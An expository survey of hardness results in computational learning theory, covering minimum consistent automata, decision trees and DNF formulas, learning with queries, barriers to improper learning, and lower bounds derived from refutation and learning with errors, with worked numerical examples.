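A classical algorithm finds the smallest automaton equivalent to a given one in polynomial time. A sample, however, leaves most strings unlabelled, and an automaton that fits it may give those strings any label. Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton that fits a sample is NP-hard. If the sample contains every string up to some length, an algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin solves the problem in polynomial time, but Angluin showed that the problem is NP-hard when even a small fraction of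 those strings is missing.

*The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1993) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a consistent deterministic finite automaton (DFA) with fewer than s^k states, for any constant k, where s is the number of states in the smallest consistent DFA. This holds even if the strings use only two symbols. It also holds if the algorithm may answer with a regular expression, a regular grammar or a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible moves for the same symbol.

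The proof starts from 1-in-3-SAT, an NP-hard problem. Its input is a list of triples of variables, and the question is whether some truth assignment makes exactly one variable in each triple true. For any prime p, a truth assignment defines a counter, an automaton that reads strings of variable names and has p states in a circle. The counter moves forward one state when it reads a true variable, stays put on a false one, and outputs 1 if it ends where it started. Suppose the triples are abc and bcd, and p is 5. Making only b true solves the instance. Each triple then moves the counter forward one state, so reading abc once and bcd four times returns it to the start. If only a is true, the same string leaves the counter one state past the start.

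From a 1-in-3-SAT instance, Pitt and Warmuth construct a sample that the counter of every solution fits. One long string with label 1 forces any automaton with fewer than p^k states into a loop. Each string that leads round the loop gives a linear equation, modulo p, for the truth values. The strings with label 0 rule out automata whose equations have no solution that also solves the instance. The smallest consistent automaton therefore has p states if the instance has a solution, and at least p^k if it does not. For p = 1,009 and k = 2, these sizes are 1,009 and 1,018,081. An algorithm that always found a consistent automaton with fewer states than the square of the minimum would return fewer than 1,018,081 states exactly when a solution exists, so it would solve 1-in-3-SAT.

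### Multiplying a small gap

Most reductions separate the two cases by much less. With set cover, the gap cannot exceed a factor of about ln m, because the greedy algorithm always finds a cover within that factor of the smallest. To rule out larger factors, proofs combine an instance with copies of itself, which multiplies the ratio between the two cases.

Sieling does this for decision trees with XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Let f be a function and g a copy of f on new variables. The smallest tree for f XOR g has a leaf count equal to the product of the leaf counts of the smallest trees for f and g. For example, the smallest tree for x1 AND x2 has three leaves. To compute (x1 AND x2) XOR (y1 AND y2), we replace each of those leaves with a tree for y1 AND y2 and swap the output labels below the leaf that had label 1, which gives nine leaves. No smaller tree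 exists, because we can rearrange any tree for the combined function into this layered form without adding leaves.

The rearrangement takes polynomial time and produces separate trees for f and g. The product of their leaf counts is at most the number of leaves in the combined tree. Suppose an algorithm always came within a factor of 16 of the minimum. For the combined function, whose minimum is 9 leaves, it would return a tree with at most 16 × 9 = 144 leaves, so one of the two extracted trees would have at most 12, which is within a factor of 4 of its minimum. Four copies would reduce the factor to 2, eight copies to about 1.41, and sixteen to about 1.19. Since 1.19 × 3 is less than 4, the smallest tree extracted from sixteen copies would be the exact minimum. However, the combined tree would have at least 3^16 leaves, or about 43 million.

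For any fixed number of copies, the construction takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm that came within some constant factor of the smallest tree could be used to reach any factor above 1. Sieling had already shown that algorithms for every factor above 1 would imply P = NP, so no constant factor is possible unless P = NP. His input is a tree that completely describes the function. The same multiplication works for a sample if the combined sample contains every pair of examples, with label 1 when the two labels differ. The seven-example sample becomes 49 examples on ten variables, and the smallest tree for them has nine leaves.

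Hancock, Jiang, Li and Tromp (1996) used a similar property for samples, starting from the shortest consistent conjunction. As Adler and Heeringa (2005) state the result in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*, no polynomial-time algorithm comes within a factor of 2^((log s)^δ) of the smallest consistent tree, for any δ < 1, unless NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms. Alekhnovich and colleagues quote a weaker version for learning from random examples, which rules out a factor of 2^((log s)^(1−γ)) for some γ > 0, assuming that NP has no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithms.

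The number of copies determines both the factor and the assumption. Suppose the original gap is a factor of 2 and the smaller tree has 1,024 leaves, a number whose base-2 logarithm is 10. With 10² = 100 copies, the gap becomes 2^100 and the smaller tree has s = 2^1000 leaves. Since 1000^(2/3) is 100, the gap equals 2^((log s)^(2/3)). Cubing the logarithm instead of squaring it would raise the exponent from 2/3 to 3/4, and higher powers bring it arbitrarily close to 1. But the number of copies grows with the instance, so the construction takes quasi-polynomial time, and a fast algorithm for trees would only give quasi-polynomial algorithms for NP.

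The factor applies only to trees that fit labelled data. Adler and Heeringa also studied Hyafil and Rivest's problem, in which every object has its own label and the goal is to minimize the average number of tests. For n objects, always choosing the test that splits the remaining objects most evenly gives an average within a factor of ln n + 1 of the optimum.

Alekhnovich and colleagues rule out every polynomial factor by replacing each variable with the XOR of several new ones. Suppose a set cover sample needs either two variables or at least six, and each is replaced with ten new variables whose XOR gives its value, so that any nine of the ten reveal nothing about it. If two original variables are enough, a tree that reads their 20 replacements has at most 2^20 leaves, about a million. If six are necessary, the tree has to read about 60 variables on typical paths and needs around 2^60 leaves,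 the cube of a million. A factor of three in the number of variables thus becomes an exponent of three in the size of the tree. The proof loses a little in the exponent, but starting from a larger gap in the number of variables can give any constant exponent.

The trees stay small enough only if the number of original variables k is at most about log n. Trying all n^k candidates then takes only n^O(log n) steps, so set cover with such a small k cannot be NP-hard unless NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms. The theorem therefore assumes that no randomised algorithm solves SAT in time 2^(n^λ) for any λ < 1. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm learns size-s trees from random examples by outputting trees, even if those trees can be any polynomial size. The assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so it could hold even if ETH is false. The theorem is compatible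 with Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's rank algorithm, whose running time and output are both larger than polynomial.

### From consistent rules to learners

If no fast algorithm can find a short consistent rule, then no proper Occam algorithm exists, but a proper PAC learner may still exist because its rule can grow as the allowed error shrinks, until it is long enough to memorise the sample.

Board and Pitt's construction turns a learner into an Occam algorithm by correcting the learner's mistakes, which would carry the hardness over to learners. But it needs a class in which corrections add little to the rule's length. When a DNF wrongly outputs 1 on some input, every term that is true there has to be changed to exclude that input. The obvious repair multiplies the number of terms by the number of mistakes. If the learner outputs 1/ε terms and makes εm mistakes on m examples, the repaired DNF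 has m terms, so it is no shorter than the list of labels. Alekhnovich and colleagues note that nobody knows whether proper learners imply proper Occam algorithms for DNF formulas, or for ANDs of threshold functions.

Pitt and Warmuth state the same limit for their theorem. It shows that, unless P = NP, any efficient learner for finite automata must output very large automata, but it does not rule out such a learner. Kearns and Valiant ruled out efficient learners for automata under cryptographic assumptions. Alekhnovich and colleagues ruled out efficient learners that must output trees or DNF formulas, without relying on cryptography. They constructed distributions on which every sufficiently accurate rule of the required form is too long for the learner to write down in the time allowed.

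### DNF formulas

The reduction from colouring turns a graph that needs c colours into a sample whose smallest consistent DNF has exactly c terms, so results on approximate colouring carry over directly. Feige and Kilian proved that it is NP-hard, under randomised reductions, to distinguish n-vertex graphs that need only about n^γ colours from those that need about n^(1−γ), for any small constant γ. Dinur, Regev and Smyth studied colourings in which certain groups of three vertices may not be all one colour. They proved that finding such a colouring with k colours is NP-hard for every constant k, even when two colours are enough.

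These results and the work of Alekhnovich and colleagues rule out the following answers for learners that see only random examples, unless RP = NP:

| Target | Answers that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee |
|---|---|
| DNF with two terms | DNF with k terms, for any constant k |
| DNF with n^γ terms | DNF with n^(1−γ) terms |
| DNF with n^λ terms, for any constant λ > 0 | DNF, or OR of threshold functions, of any polynomial size |
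| AND of two threshold functions | AND of k threshold functions, for any constant k |

The third row is the strongest for DNF targets of growing size, because "polynomial" there means polynomial in n, the target's size and 1/ε. Every term is a threshold function. For example, x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3 is true exactly when x1 + x2 − x3 is at least 2. An OR of thresholds can therefore be much shorter than any equivalent DNF, and the learner still cannot find one. The same holds for an AND of ORs if the learner must answer with an AND of thresholds. The theorem does not cover other forms of answer.

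To prove it, Alekhnovich and colleagues combine a graph with itself r times. Each example has r blocks of n bits, one bit per vertex. An example with label 1 marks one vertex in every block. An example with label 0 marks both ends of an edge in one block, leaves another block empty, and marks one vertex in each of the rest. If the graph can be coloured with c colours, a DNF with c^r terms fits the examples. Each term picks a colour for every block and excludes all vertices of other colours. If the graph needs many colours, each threshold function can correctly classify only a small share of the examples with label 1, unless it also misclassifies many with label 0.

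Suppose a learner's running time is at most the number of variables times (s/ε)². The proof uses r = 28 and a graph that needs either at most n^(1/28) or at least n^(27/28) colours. In the first case, a DNF with n terms fits. The sample has 28n variables, which is fewer than n² for large n, and the proof sets ε = 1/n^6, so the learner takes at most n² × n² × n^12 = n^16 steps. In the second case, every OR of thresholds with error below ε has more than n^21 parts, and a learner cannot write that many in n^16 steps. The learner's success or failure therefore shows which kind of graph produced the sample. A slower learner requires more blocks and a wider gap in the number of colours, and the proof can provide both for any polynomial running time. The full sample has n^28 examples with label 1, but the reduction only has to draw random ones.

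That proof rules out only learners with very small error. Khot and Saket (2008), in *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions*, removed this limitation for targets with two terms. They showed that, unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee a DNF with at most t terms, for any constant t, that is right on even slightly more than half of the inputs. Always giving the more common label is already right on at least half of them, so the learner can guarantee almost no improvement over a constant answer.

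The best known proper algorithm for DNF, from Alekhnovich and colleagues, runs in time n^O(√(n log s)), which is slow but faster than trying every formula. If all terms have at most b literals, the algorithm can treat each possible term as a single new variable and find a suitable OR of them by elimination. Otherwise, some literal occurs in at least a fraction b/(2n) of the long terms. The algorithm tests that variable, and all those terms disappear on the branch where the literal is false. The result is a tree whose leaves each hold a DNF with short terms, and the algorithm rewrites this tree as one DNF. The choice b = √(n log s) balances the time spent on elimination against the time spent on branching. For n = 100 and s = 100, the exponent is above 20 even without the hidden constant, so the algorithm is of theoretical interest only.

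A complete truth table makes approximation much easier. With N = 2^n entries, an algorithm can list every term that is never true on a 0 entry, then apply greedy cover to the entries with label 1. The result is within a factor of O(log N) of the smallest DNF, and Allender and colleagues construct a function on which greedy cover is that far off. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor below (log N)^γ, for some γ > 0, unless NP has quasi-polynomial algorithms. Feldman proved the same kind of bound assuming only P ≠ NP. Khot and Saket raised the exponent to any constant below 1, again assuming that NP has no quasi-polynomial algorithms, so greedy cover is close to the best possible.

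### Learners that can ask questions

The learners so far see only random examples. A learner with membership queries, which return the label of any input it chooses, can easily find the target behind the set cover samples. If the target is x1 AND x2 on five variables, the learner can query the five inputs that differ from 11111 in one bit. The inputs 01111 and 10111 have label 0 and the other three have label 1, so these queries identify the target. The reduction could not be used to answer them, because its target is the AND of the variables in a smallest cover, and finding those variables requires solving the set cover problem.

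Query algorithms had also come close to learning trees properly. If a tree's output never changes from 1 to 0 when a variable changes from 0 to 1, Valiant's 1984 algorithm finds a DNF no larger than the tree. Bshouty's algorithm handles all trees in polynomial time, but outputs a formula with three layers of gates. The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues outputs a tree in almost polynomial time when inputs are uniformly distributed.

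Feldman (2009) gave the first NP-hardness result for PAC learning with queries. Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can learn DNF formulas by outputting DNF formulas, even if it can make queries. The result applies when the required error shrinks polynomially as n grows.

For decision trees, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, give a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices of a graph as possible so that every edge has a chosen end. The target function has one variable per vertex and outputs 1 if the variables equal to 1 are exactly the two ends of some edge. The reduction can compute this function quickly from the graph alone, so it can answer every query without knowing a small cover.

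The size of the target's smallest tree nevertheless depends on the smallest vertex cover. The all-0 input has label 0 and follows some path to a leaf. If that path tested neither end of some edge, the input that marks just that edge would reach the same leaf, but its label is 1. The variables on the path must therefore form a vertex cover. Conversely, a tree can test the vertices of a smallest cover in turn and output 0 if all are absent. If one is present, the tree looks for a neighbour and then checks that all other vertices are absent.

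These final checks can add so much to the tree's size that it no longer separates graphs with small covers from those with large ones. For a graph with n vertices, M edges and a smallest cover of k vertices, the smallest tree has size at least k + M, but the tree just described may have size k + M + Mn. With 100 vertices and 150 edges, a cover of 60 gives an upper limit of 15,210, while a smallest cover of 66 gives a lower limit of only 216. Koch and colleagues therefore add ℓ further copies of the variables, which multiplies k + M by ℓ + 1 but leaves the Mn term unchanged. With ℓ + 1 = 10,000, a cover of 60 allows a tree of size 2,115,000, while a smallest cover of 66 forces every tree to have size at least 2,160,000, so the size of the smallest tree now distinguishes the two cases.

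This leaves open whether a small tree could be nearly right. To rule this out, Koch and colleagues select a small set of inputs that already forces a large tree. Some of these inputs force a long path, and the others force large subtrees along it. Every small tree is inaccurate under a distribution concentrated on these inputs. A further construction raises every small tree's error to at least a constant, whereas earlier hardness results for trees applied only to error that shrinks as n grows. Therefore, for some constant ε, no polynomial-time algorithm with queries can output a size-s tree with error at most ε for every target that has one, unless RP = NP.

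Their proof works even if the learner receives the target as a tree, along with a full description of the distribution. This learner already knows every label, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding a smaller tree, and queries do not help because they only supply labels.

*Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024), by the same researchers, shows that the task remains NP-hard even if the learner may output a tree larger than the minimum by any constant factor. Under the stronger assumption that SAT has no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm, the factor rises to 2^((log s)^γ) for some constant γ > 0. That is less than any power of s, so the theorem does not rule out a learner with queries that outputs a tree of size s².

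### Formulas without negation

A monotone formula uses AND and OR but not NOT. A monotone circuit uses the same gates but can reuse a gate's output, so the smallest circuit for a function is never larger than the smallest formula and may be much smaller. Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues (2026), in *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size*, prove that learning a monotone formula of size n on n variables from random examples takes time n^Ω(log n). This holds even if the learner may answer with a monotone circuit of size n^((log n)^(1−α)) for any constant α > 0, which is larger than every polynomial. The proof assumes the randomised ETH, the hypothesis that 3-SAT takes exponential time even for algorithms that flip coins.

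The hardness result for fitting a sample is just as strong. Under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest consistent monotone formula or circuit within a factor of N^(1−c), where N is the length of the sample in bits and c is any positive constant. A trivial method nearly matches this limit. For each example labeled 1, it takes the AND of the variables that are 1 in that example, and then it takes the OR of these terms. The resulting formula fits every sample that a monotone function can fit, and its size is at most about N.

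Set cover could not produce such a gap, so Cavalar and colleagues start from Resolution, a method for proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Each step takes two clauses, one containing x and the other NOT x, and derives the OR of everything else in them. Such a proof, called a refutation, ends when it derives the empty clause. Atserias and Müller had shown how to turn a 3-SAT formula F into a new formula that is easy to refute if F is satisfiable and very hard otherwise. Cavalar and colleagues build a variant with about 2^√n variables, where n is now the number of variables in F. If F is satisfiable, the variant has a refutation in which no chain of steps is longer than about √n. If F is unsatisfiable, every refutation contains a clause with at least 2^Ω(√n) literals.

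"Lifting" theorems convert these properties of refutations into the sizes of monotone formulas and circuits. A refutation with short chains gives a small monotone formula, while the need for long clauses means that every monotone circuit is large. A learner that finds a reasonably small circuit therefore reveals whether F is satisfiable. The new problem has V variables, where log V is about √n, so if 3-SAT takes 2^Ω(n) steps, the learner takes V^Ω(log V) steps.

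The October 2026 algorithm for 3-SAT refuted both the ETH and its randomised version, so this bound no longer follows. The reduction still holds, so a polynomial-time learner would solve 3-SAT in randomised time 2^O(√n).

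## Letting the learner answer with a different kind of rule

The hardness proofs for DNF formulas and decision trees show only that a fast learner cannot always write its rule as a short formula or tree. The learner might still predict the labels with a rule of another form, as it can for DNF formulas with three terms.

### Three terms as an AND of clauses

A clause is an OR of literals, and an AND of clauses is a formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF. A k-CNF has at most k literals in each clause. OR distributes over AND much as multiplication distributes over addition, so (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3 AND x5) is the same function as

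(x1 OR NOT x3) AND (x1 OR x5) AND (x2 OR NOT x3) AND (x2 OR x5).

A DNF can be rewritten as a CNF with one clause for each way of choosing one literal from every term. If a term is true, so are all its literals, and every clause contains one of them. If all the terms are false, each has a false literal, and the clause made of those literals is false. With three terms, each clause has at most three literals, so every three-term DNF can be written as a 3-CNF.

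Servedio describes how elimination learns 3-CNF formulas. The algorithm starts with all clauses of at most three literals, deletes every clause that is false on some example with label 1, and outputs the AND of the rest. It treats each clause as a new variable and learns a conjunction of these variables. Elimination works for every distribution, so it doesn't matter that the new variables depend on each other. The algorithm never deletes a clause of the target, so its rule outputs 0 wherever the target does.

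The complete graph on four vertices gave a sample of ten examples that no three-term DNF fits. The four strings with exactly one 0 have label 1, and the six with exactly two 0s have label 0. An AND of clauses with at most two literals each fits this sample. Elimination removes all eight single literals and every two-literal clause that contains a NOT, because each is false on some example with label 1. It keeps the six clauses that join two different variables with OR, such as x1 OR x2, because these are false only when both variables are 0, which never happens in an example with label 1. Each string with two 0s makes one of the six clauses false, so their AND fits all ten examples.

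The AND of the clauses xi OR xj, with one clause for each edge of the graph, outputs 1 on every vertex input and 0 on every edge input. It therefore fits the sample whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring. If a learner may answer with an AND of clauses, its answer doesn't show whether a 3-colouring exists, so the proof that three-term DNF formulas are hard to learn no longer applies.

### The price in data and readability

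There are (2n)^3 ways to pick three literals in order, or 8 million for n = 100. Removing duplicates and clauses that contain both a variable and its negation leaves 1,313,600 clauses. The learner may output any subset of them, so with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the Occam bound requires about 18.2 million examples. Exhaustive search for a three-term DNF would need only 6,684 examples, but it would have to check up to 27^100 formulas.

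Some of this need for data is unavoidable for a learner of all 3-CNF formulas. Consider the 161,700 inputs on 100 variables that have exactly three 0s. For each one, the OR of its three 0 variables is false on that input and true on the others. An AND of such clauses can therefore label these inputs in any way, so the VC dimension is at least 161,700, and some targets require more than 101,000 examples. This argument does not apply when the target is a three-term DNF. Servedio notes that, as far as anyone knows, an algorithm for k-term DNF formulas could run in time polynomial in both n and k, but for constant k nobody has improved on n^O(k) in four decades.

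The greedy cover method reduces the number of examples needed when the terms are short. Three terms of five literals each expand into at most 125 clauses. If greedy cover chooses among the clauses that survive elimination, it outputs at most 125(ln m + 1) of them. At 21 bits per clause, the bound falls to about 515,000 examples. The rule may still have more than 1,700 clauses, which makes it much harder to read than the three-term target. Unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can always turn such a rule back into an accurate three-term DNF, because running greedy cover and then that procedure would properly learn three-term DNF in polynomial time.

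Running time grows much more slowly with k when the learner can ask questions. An algorithm by Blum and Rudich from the 1990s takes time polynomial in n and 2^k, using membership queries and *equivalence queries*. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a rule and receives an input on which the rule is wrong, if there is one. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) reduces the factor 2^k to 2^Õ(√k), where the tilde hides powers of log k. A PAC learner can replace each equivalence query with a batch of random examples, since a rule that agrees with all of them probably has a small error.

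### Polynomials for DNF formulas with many terms

With 100 variables and ten terms, the clause method would have to consider around 10^23 clauses. The best known method for large DNF formulas uses *polynomial threshold functions*, which output 1 exactly when a given polynomial in the variables is at least 0. For example, (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3 AND x5) is true exactly when x1x2 + (1 − x3)x5 − 1 ≥ 0. This polynomial has degree 2 because no product in it has more than two variables.

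To fit such a rule, the learner treats every product of at most d variables as a new variable. Each example then gives one linear inequality that the unknown coefficients must satisfy, and linear programming finds a solution in time polynomial in the number of products, which is at most about n^d. The running time therefore depends on how low the degree d can be. Writing each term as a product gives a degree equal to the length of the longest term, which may be n.

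Chebyshev polynomials can lower the degree of a polynomial that computes a DNF. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 100 stays between −1 and 1 when its input does, but it is at least 2 at 1.0001. Suppose we count the true literals in a term with 10,001 literals, divide by 10,000 and apply the polynomial. The result is between −1 and 1 if the term is false and at least 2 if it is true. Its tenth power is between 0 and 1 for a false term and at least 1,024 for a true one. With 1,000 such terms, the sum of these powers is at most 1,000 when every term is false and at least 1,024 when any term is true, so comparing the sum with 1,024 computes the DNF. The polynomial has degree 1,000 instead of 10,001.

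In general this gives a degree of about √n log s for s terms. Klivans and Servedio lowered the degree by first shortening the terms. As in the proper algorithm for DNF, a decision tree tests variables that occur in many long terms until only terms of at most b literals remain. The tests add about (n/b) log s to the degree, and the Chebyshev polynomials at the leaves add about √b log s. With a million variables and b = 10,000, each part is about 100 log s, compared with 1,000 log s without the tree. Choosing b = n^(2/3) is best and gives degree n^(1/3) log s up to logarithmic factors. For DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, the running time is 2^Õ(n^(1/3)).

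Nobody appears to have beaten this running time for general DNF formulas in more than two decades, and Chen, Fatehpuria and colleagues (2026) still give it as the known one in *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings*. For an OR of CNF formulas, one layer deeper than a DNF, no algorithm with time 2^o(n) is known. Chen and colleagues reach 2^(n − cn) when these circuits have polynomial size, where the constant c > 0 shrinks as the degree of the polynomial grows. The n^(1/3) algorithm is far from practical. With 100 variables and 100 terms, n^(1/3) log2 s is about 31, and there are around 10^26 products of at most 31 variables.

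Polynomials of lower degree are not always enough, because Minsky and Papert found a DNF with n^(1/3) terms that requires degree proportional to n^(1/3). *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) shows that using features other than products does not help either. The proof divides the n variables into m = n^(1/3) blocks of m² variables each and considers DNF formulas with one term in each block. By a theorem of Razborov and Sherstov, any fixed list of features whose weighted sums can express all these formulas must have at least 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) entries.

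But a learner can handle these formulas faster without a fixed list of features. If the two labels are about equally common, some term must be true on at least a fraction 1/(3m) of the inputs, since together the m terms account for all the 1s. That term is never true where the label is 0, so it predicts the label slightly better than guessing. Patel's learner looks for the best conjunction in each block separately, using a recent algorithm for conjunctions that tolerates wrong labels, and then boosts the result. It runs in time 2^Õ(n^(2/9)). With a million variables, m is 100, while n^(2/9) is about 22. The learner has to know the blocks in advance, so this does not improve the bound for DNF in general, but it shows that learning can be faster than the limit on fixed features allows.

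### Why NP-hardness has not settled improper learning

The colouring reduction can use the learner's answer only because that answer must have three terms. An improper learner may return a rule of any form, so the reduction can only check how well the rule predicts. To prove hardness for improper learners, the reduction would need labels that are predictable when the original instance has one answer and that no fast program can predict when it has the other.

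Applebaum, Barak and Xiao gave strong evidence in 2008 that the usual kind of reduction cannot do this, a result that Blanc, Koch and colleagues explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025). Such a reduction turns an instance of an NP-hard problem into several sources of labelled examples, gives them all to the learner, and decides the instance by evaluating the rules that come back. If such a reduction existed for improper learning, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes above NP, built from questions that alternate "is there" with "for all", and most researchers believe that every level is larger than the one below. The result does not show that improper learning is easy or rule out other proofs, such as reductions that call the learner in many rounds and choose each call after seeing the previous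 answers.

Some assumption of this type is necessary. Pitt and Valiant observed that if RP = NP, then almost every class that theorists study is learnable in polynomial time, from a number of examples proportional to its VC dimension. A proof that one of these classes is hard to learn would therefore prove that RP ≠ NP.

### A class built from SAT

Blanc and colleagues avoid the barrier by limiting the number of examples. Their class has one rule for each SAT formula φ. Each input consists of a formula and a position i. If the input's formula is φ, the rule outputs the i-th bit of an encoded version of φ's first satisfying assignment in alphabetical order. It outputs 0 on all other inputs, and on every input if φ has no satisfying assignment. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so the assignment can be recovered even if a small constant fraction of the bits are wrong. Every rule is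 a small decision tree that checks whether the input contains φ and then looks up the bit.

Suppose that φ has 100 variables and the code turns 100 bits into 1,000. For a learner with unlimited time, 93 examples are enough to reach ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Any example with label 1 contains φ, so the learner can search all 2^100 assignments for the first one that satisfies it. If at least 5 per cent of inputs have label 1, the sample includes one with probability at least 99 per cent. Otherwise the constant rule 0 is accurate enough. The class has a VC dimension of only 1.

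A fast learner can instead memorise the inputs it has seen labelled 1 and output 0 on everything else. There are at most 1,000 such inputs, so by the Occam bound it needs about 14,000 examples. With n variables, the number of examples the fast learner needs is proportional to n, whereas the number the slow learner needs does not depend on n.

Blanc and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time learner can come close to the smaller number of examples unless RP = NP. Suppose a fast learner needs only 20 examples. To test whether φ is satisfiable, we draw 20 random positions and combine φ with each to form 20 inputs. We don't know their labels, but there are only 2^20 possible labelings, about a million, so we try them all. For each labeling, we run the learner, evaluate its rule at all 1,000 positions, decode the resulting string and check whether the decoded assignment satisfies φ.

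If φ is satisfiable, one of the guesses has all 20 labels right. With that guess, the learner will probably return a rule that is wrong at only a few positions, and the decoder corrects those. If φ is not satisfiable, no assignment can pass the check, so the test never wrongly answers "yes". With m examples, the test runs the learner 2^m times, which is polynomial in n when m is O(log n). So unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm learns this class from O(log n) examples, whatever form its rule takes.

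The code compensates for a PAC learner's errors on some inputs. Without it, an accurate rule could still give an assignment with a few wrong bits, which might not be a satisfying assignment. The limit on examples avoids the 2008 barrier. Nearly all the guessed samples match no rule in the class, and the learner may return anything on them, but one correct guess is enough. A learner that needs 14,000 examples may see all 1,000 positions, so the test would have to try up to 2^1000 labellings.

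The theorem gives a trade-off between data and computing time. It does not show that the class is hard to learn, since a learner with enough data can learn it quickly. A sharper version, in which a learner given even a constant times n examples still needs exponential time, assumed the randomised ETH and no longer follows. Blanc and colleagues prove a similar trade-off for uniformly distributed inputs and suggest that the method might extend to decision lists.

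### Learning as codebreaking

Most evidence against improper learning comes from cryptography instead. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore encrypt random bits to produce as many labelled examples as they like, each a ciphertext labelled with its bit. The rule behind the labels is decryption with the secret key. A learner that predicts the labels of new ciphertexts has broken the encryption, even if its rule looks nothing like the decryption procedure. Kearns and Valiant used this method for Boolean formulas and finite automata, and it applies to any class of rules that can express decryption.

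DNF formulas are so simple that such evidence took much longer to find for them. In 2016, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz based a proof on the difficulty of *refuting* random formulas, which means recognising that they are unsatisfiable. A random k-SAT formula with many clauses almost never has a satisfying assignment, but proving this for a given formula may be hard. A refuting algorithm must usually classify random formulas as unsatisfiable, and it must usually classify each satisfiable formula as satisfiable. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assumed that for every polynomial number of clauses, there is some constant k for which no polynomial-time algorithm can do both.

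*On Learning versus Refutation* (Vadhan, 2017) gives a short version of the argument. Given a long list of clauses, we flip a coin to build each example. On heads, we bundle the next clauses from the list and label the bundle 1. On tails, we bundle random clauses and label the bundle 0.

If some assignment satisfies the whole list, it satisfies every bundle with label 1. It makes a random clause of three literals false with probability 1/8, so a bundle of 67 random clauses almost certainly contains a false one. The labels therefore follow the rule "this assignment satisfies the bundle", and a learner can predict them. If the clauses on the list are themselves random, the two kinds of bundle have the same distribution, and no learner can predict the labels better than chance. Testing the learner's predictions on new bundles therefore refutes random formulas.

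If each bundle lists, for every clause and every literal, whether the clause contains the literal, then the rule is an AND of ORs with one OR for each clause. Its negation is a DNF with one term for each clause, 67 in this example. So a polynomial-time learner for DNF, even an improper one, would contradict the assumption.

This evidence gives a lower bound far below the running time of the best known algorithm. A bundle must contain more than 2^k clauses to be likely to include a false one, so k is at most logarithmic in the size of the DNF. Even if refutation needs about n^k clauses, which Vadhan calls the strongest plausible version of the assumption, the resulting lower bound on the number of examples is quasi-polynomial at best, whereas the algorithm takes time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)). Vadhan also proves that learning DNF formulas is equivalent to a different refutation problem, in which the equations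 may be arbitrary but their right-hand sides are random bits. If that problem takes exponential time, so does learning DNF formulas.

### Hiding a secret key in a few variables

Vardi proves hardness for juntas and decision trees under a widely used cryptographic assumption, the hardness of *learning with errors* (LWE). The secret is a list of n whole numbers modulo q. Each sample has a list of n random numbers and their inner product with the secret (the sum of the products of matching entries) modulo q, plus a small random error. The LWE assumption is that no fast algorithm can distinguish these samples from purely random numbers. Vardi takes q = n² and assumes that every algorithm that can do so needs time 2^Ω(n). N is the number of Boolean variables in the learning problem.

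The proof uses Regev's encryption scheme, in which the public key is a set of LWE samples. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the samples to get a list u and a number w, then adds q/2 to w if the bit is 1. To decrypt, the holder of the secret subtracts the inner product of u and the secret from w. The result is close to 0 if the bit is 0 and close to q/2 if it is 1.

Decryption in this form uses every entry of u, so it isn't a rule on few variables. Vardi therefore splits the secret into blocks and rewrites each ciphertext as a longer input. For each block, this input includes a table of the inner products of the matching part of u with every possible value of the block. Anyone can compute these tables from u without knowing the secret. The secret then only determines which entry to read from each table.

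For example, suppose the secret is (3, 5, 1, 2) modulo 16, and a ciphertext has u = (2, 7, 4, 1) and w = 8. With blocks of two numbers, each table has 16² = 256 entries. The first table contains 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which is 9 modulo 16, at the position for (3, 5). The second contains 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6 at the position for (1, 2). Subtracting 9 and 6 from w gives −7, or 9 modulo 16, which is close to 8, so the bit is 1. The two tables and w take 2,052 bits. Decryption reads 12 of these bits, and for a given secret it reads the same 12 positions in every ciphertext, so the decryption rule is a 12-junta. With blocks of one number, the tables and w would take 260 bits, but decryption would read 20 of them.

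Longer blocks thus mean fewer relevant variables but much larger tables. Vardi also rounds the numbers in the tables. The decryption error is less than q/8, while the two possible results are about q/2 apart, so small rounding errors do not change the result. With J blocks, about log J bits per number are enough, and the rule depends on about J log J variables.

To attack LWE, an algorithm uses the numbers it has to classify as a public key. It encrypts random bits, gives the learner the expanded ciphertexts with their labels, and tests the learner's rule on one new ciphertext. If the numbers are real LWE samples, a learner with ε = δ = 0.1 gets the bit right at least about 81 per cent of the time. If they are random, the ciphertext contains almost no information about the bit, and any rule is right about half the time. This gap lets the algorithm distinguish the two cases. The argument works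 for any form of rule, so it covers improper learners.

The size of the secret that fits into N variables determines the bound. If the rule may depend on log N variables, the encoding can hold a secret of about (log N)²/(log log N)² numbers. An attack on LWE needs time exponential in that length, and 2^((log N)²/(log log N)²) is the same as N^(log N/(log log N)²). The assumption therefore rules out any learner for (log N)-juntas, or for trees of N leaves or fewer, whose running time is

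N^o(log N/(log log N)²).

The rank algorithm learns these trees in time N^O(log N), so the two exponents differ only by a factor of (log log N)², though that factor is large at ordinary sizes. For N = 2^64, the exponents are 64 and about 1.8, ignoring constants.

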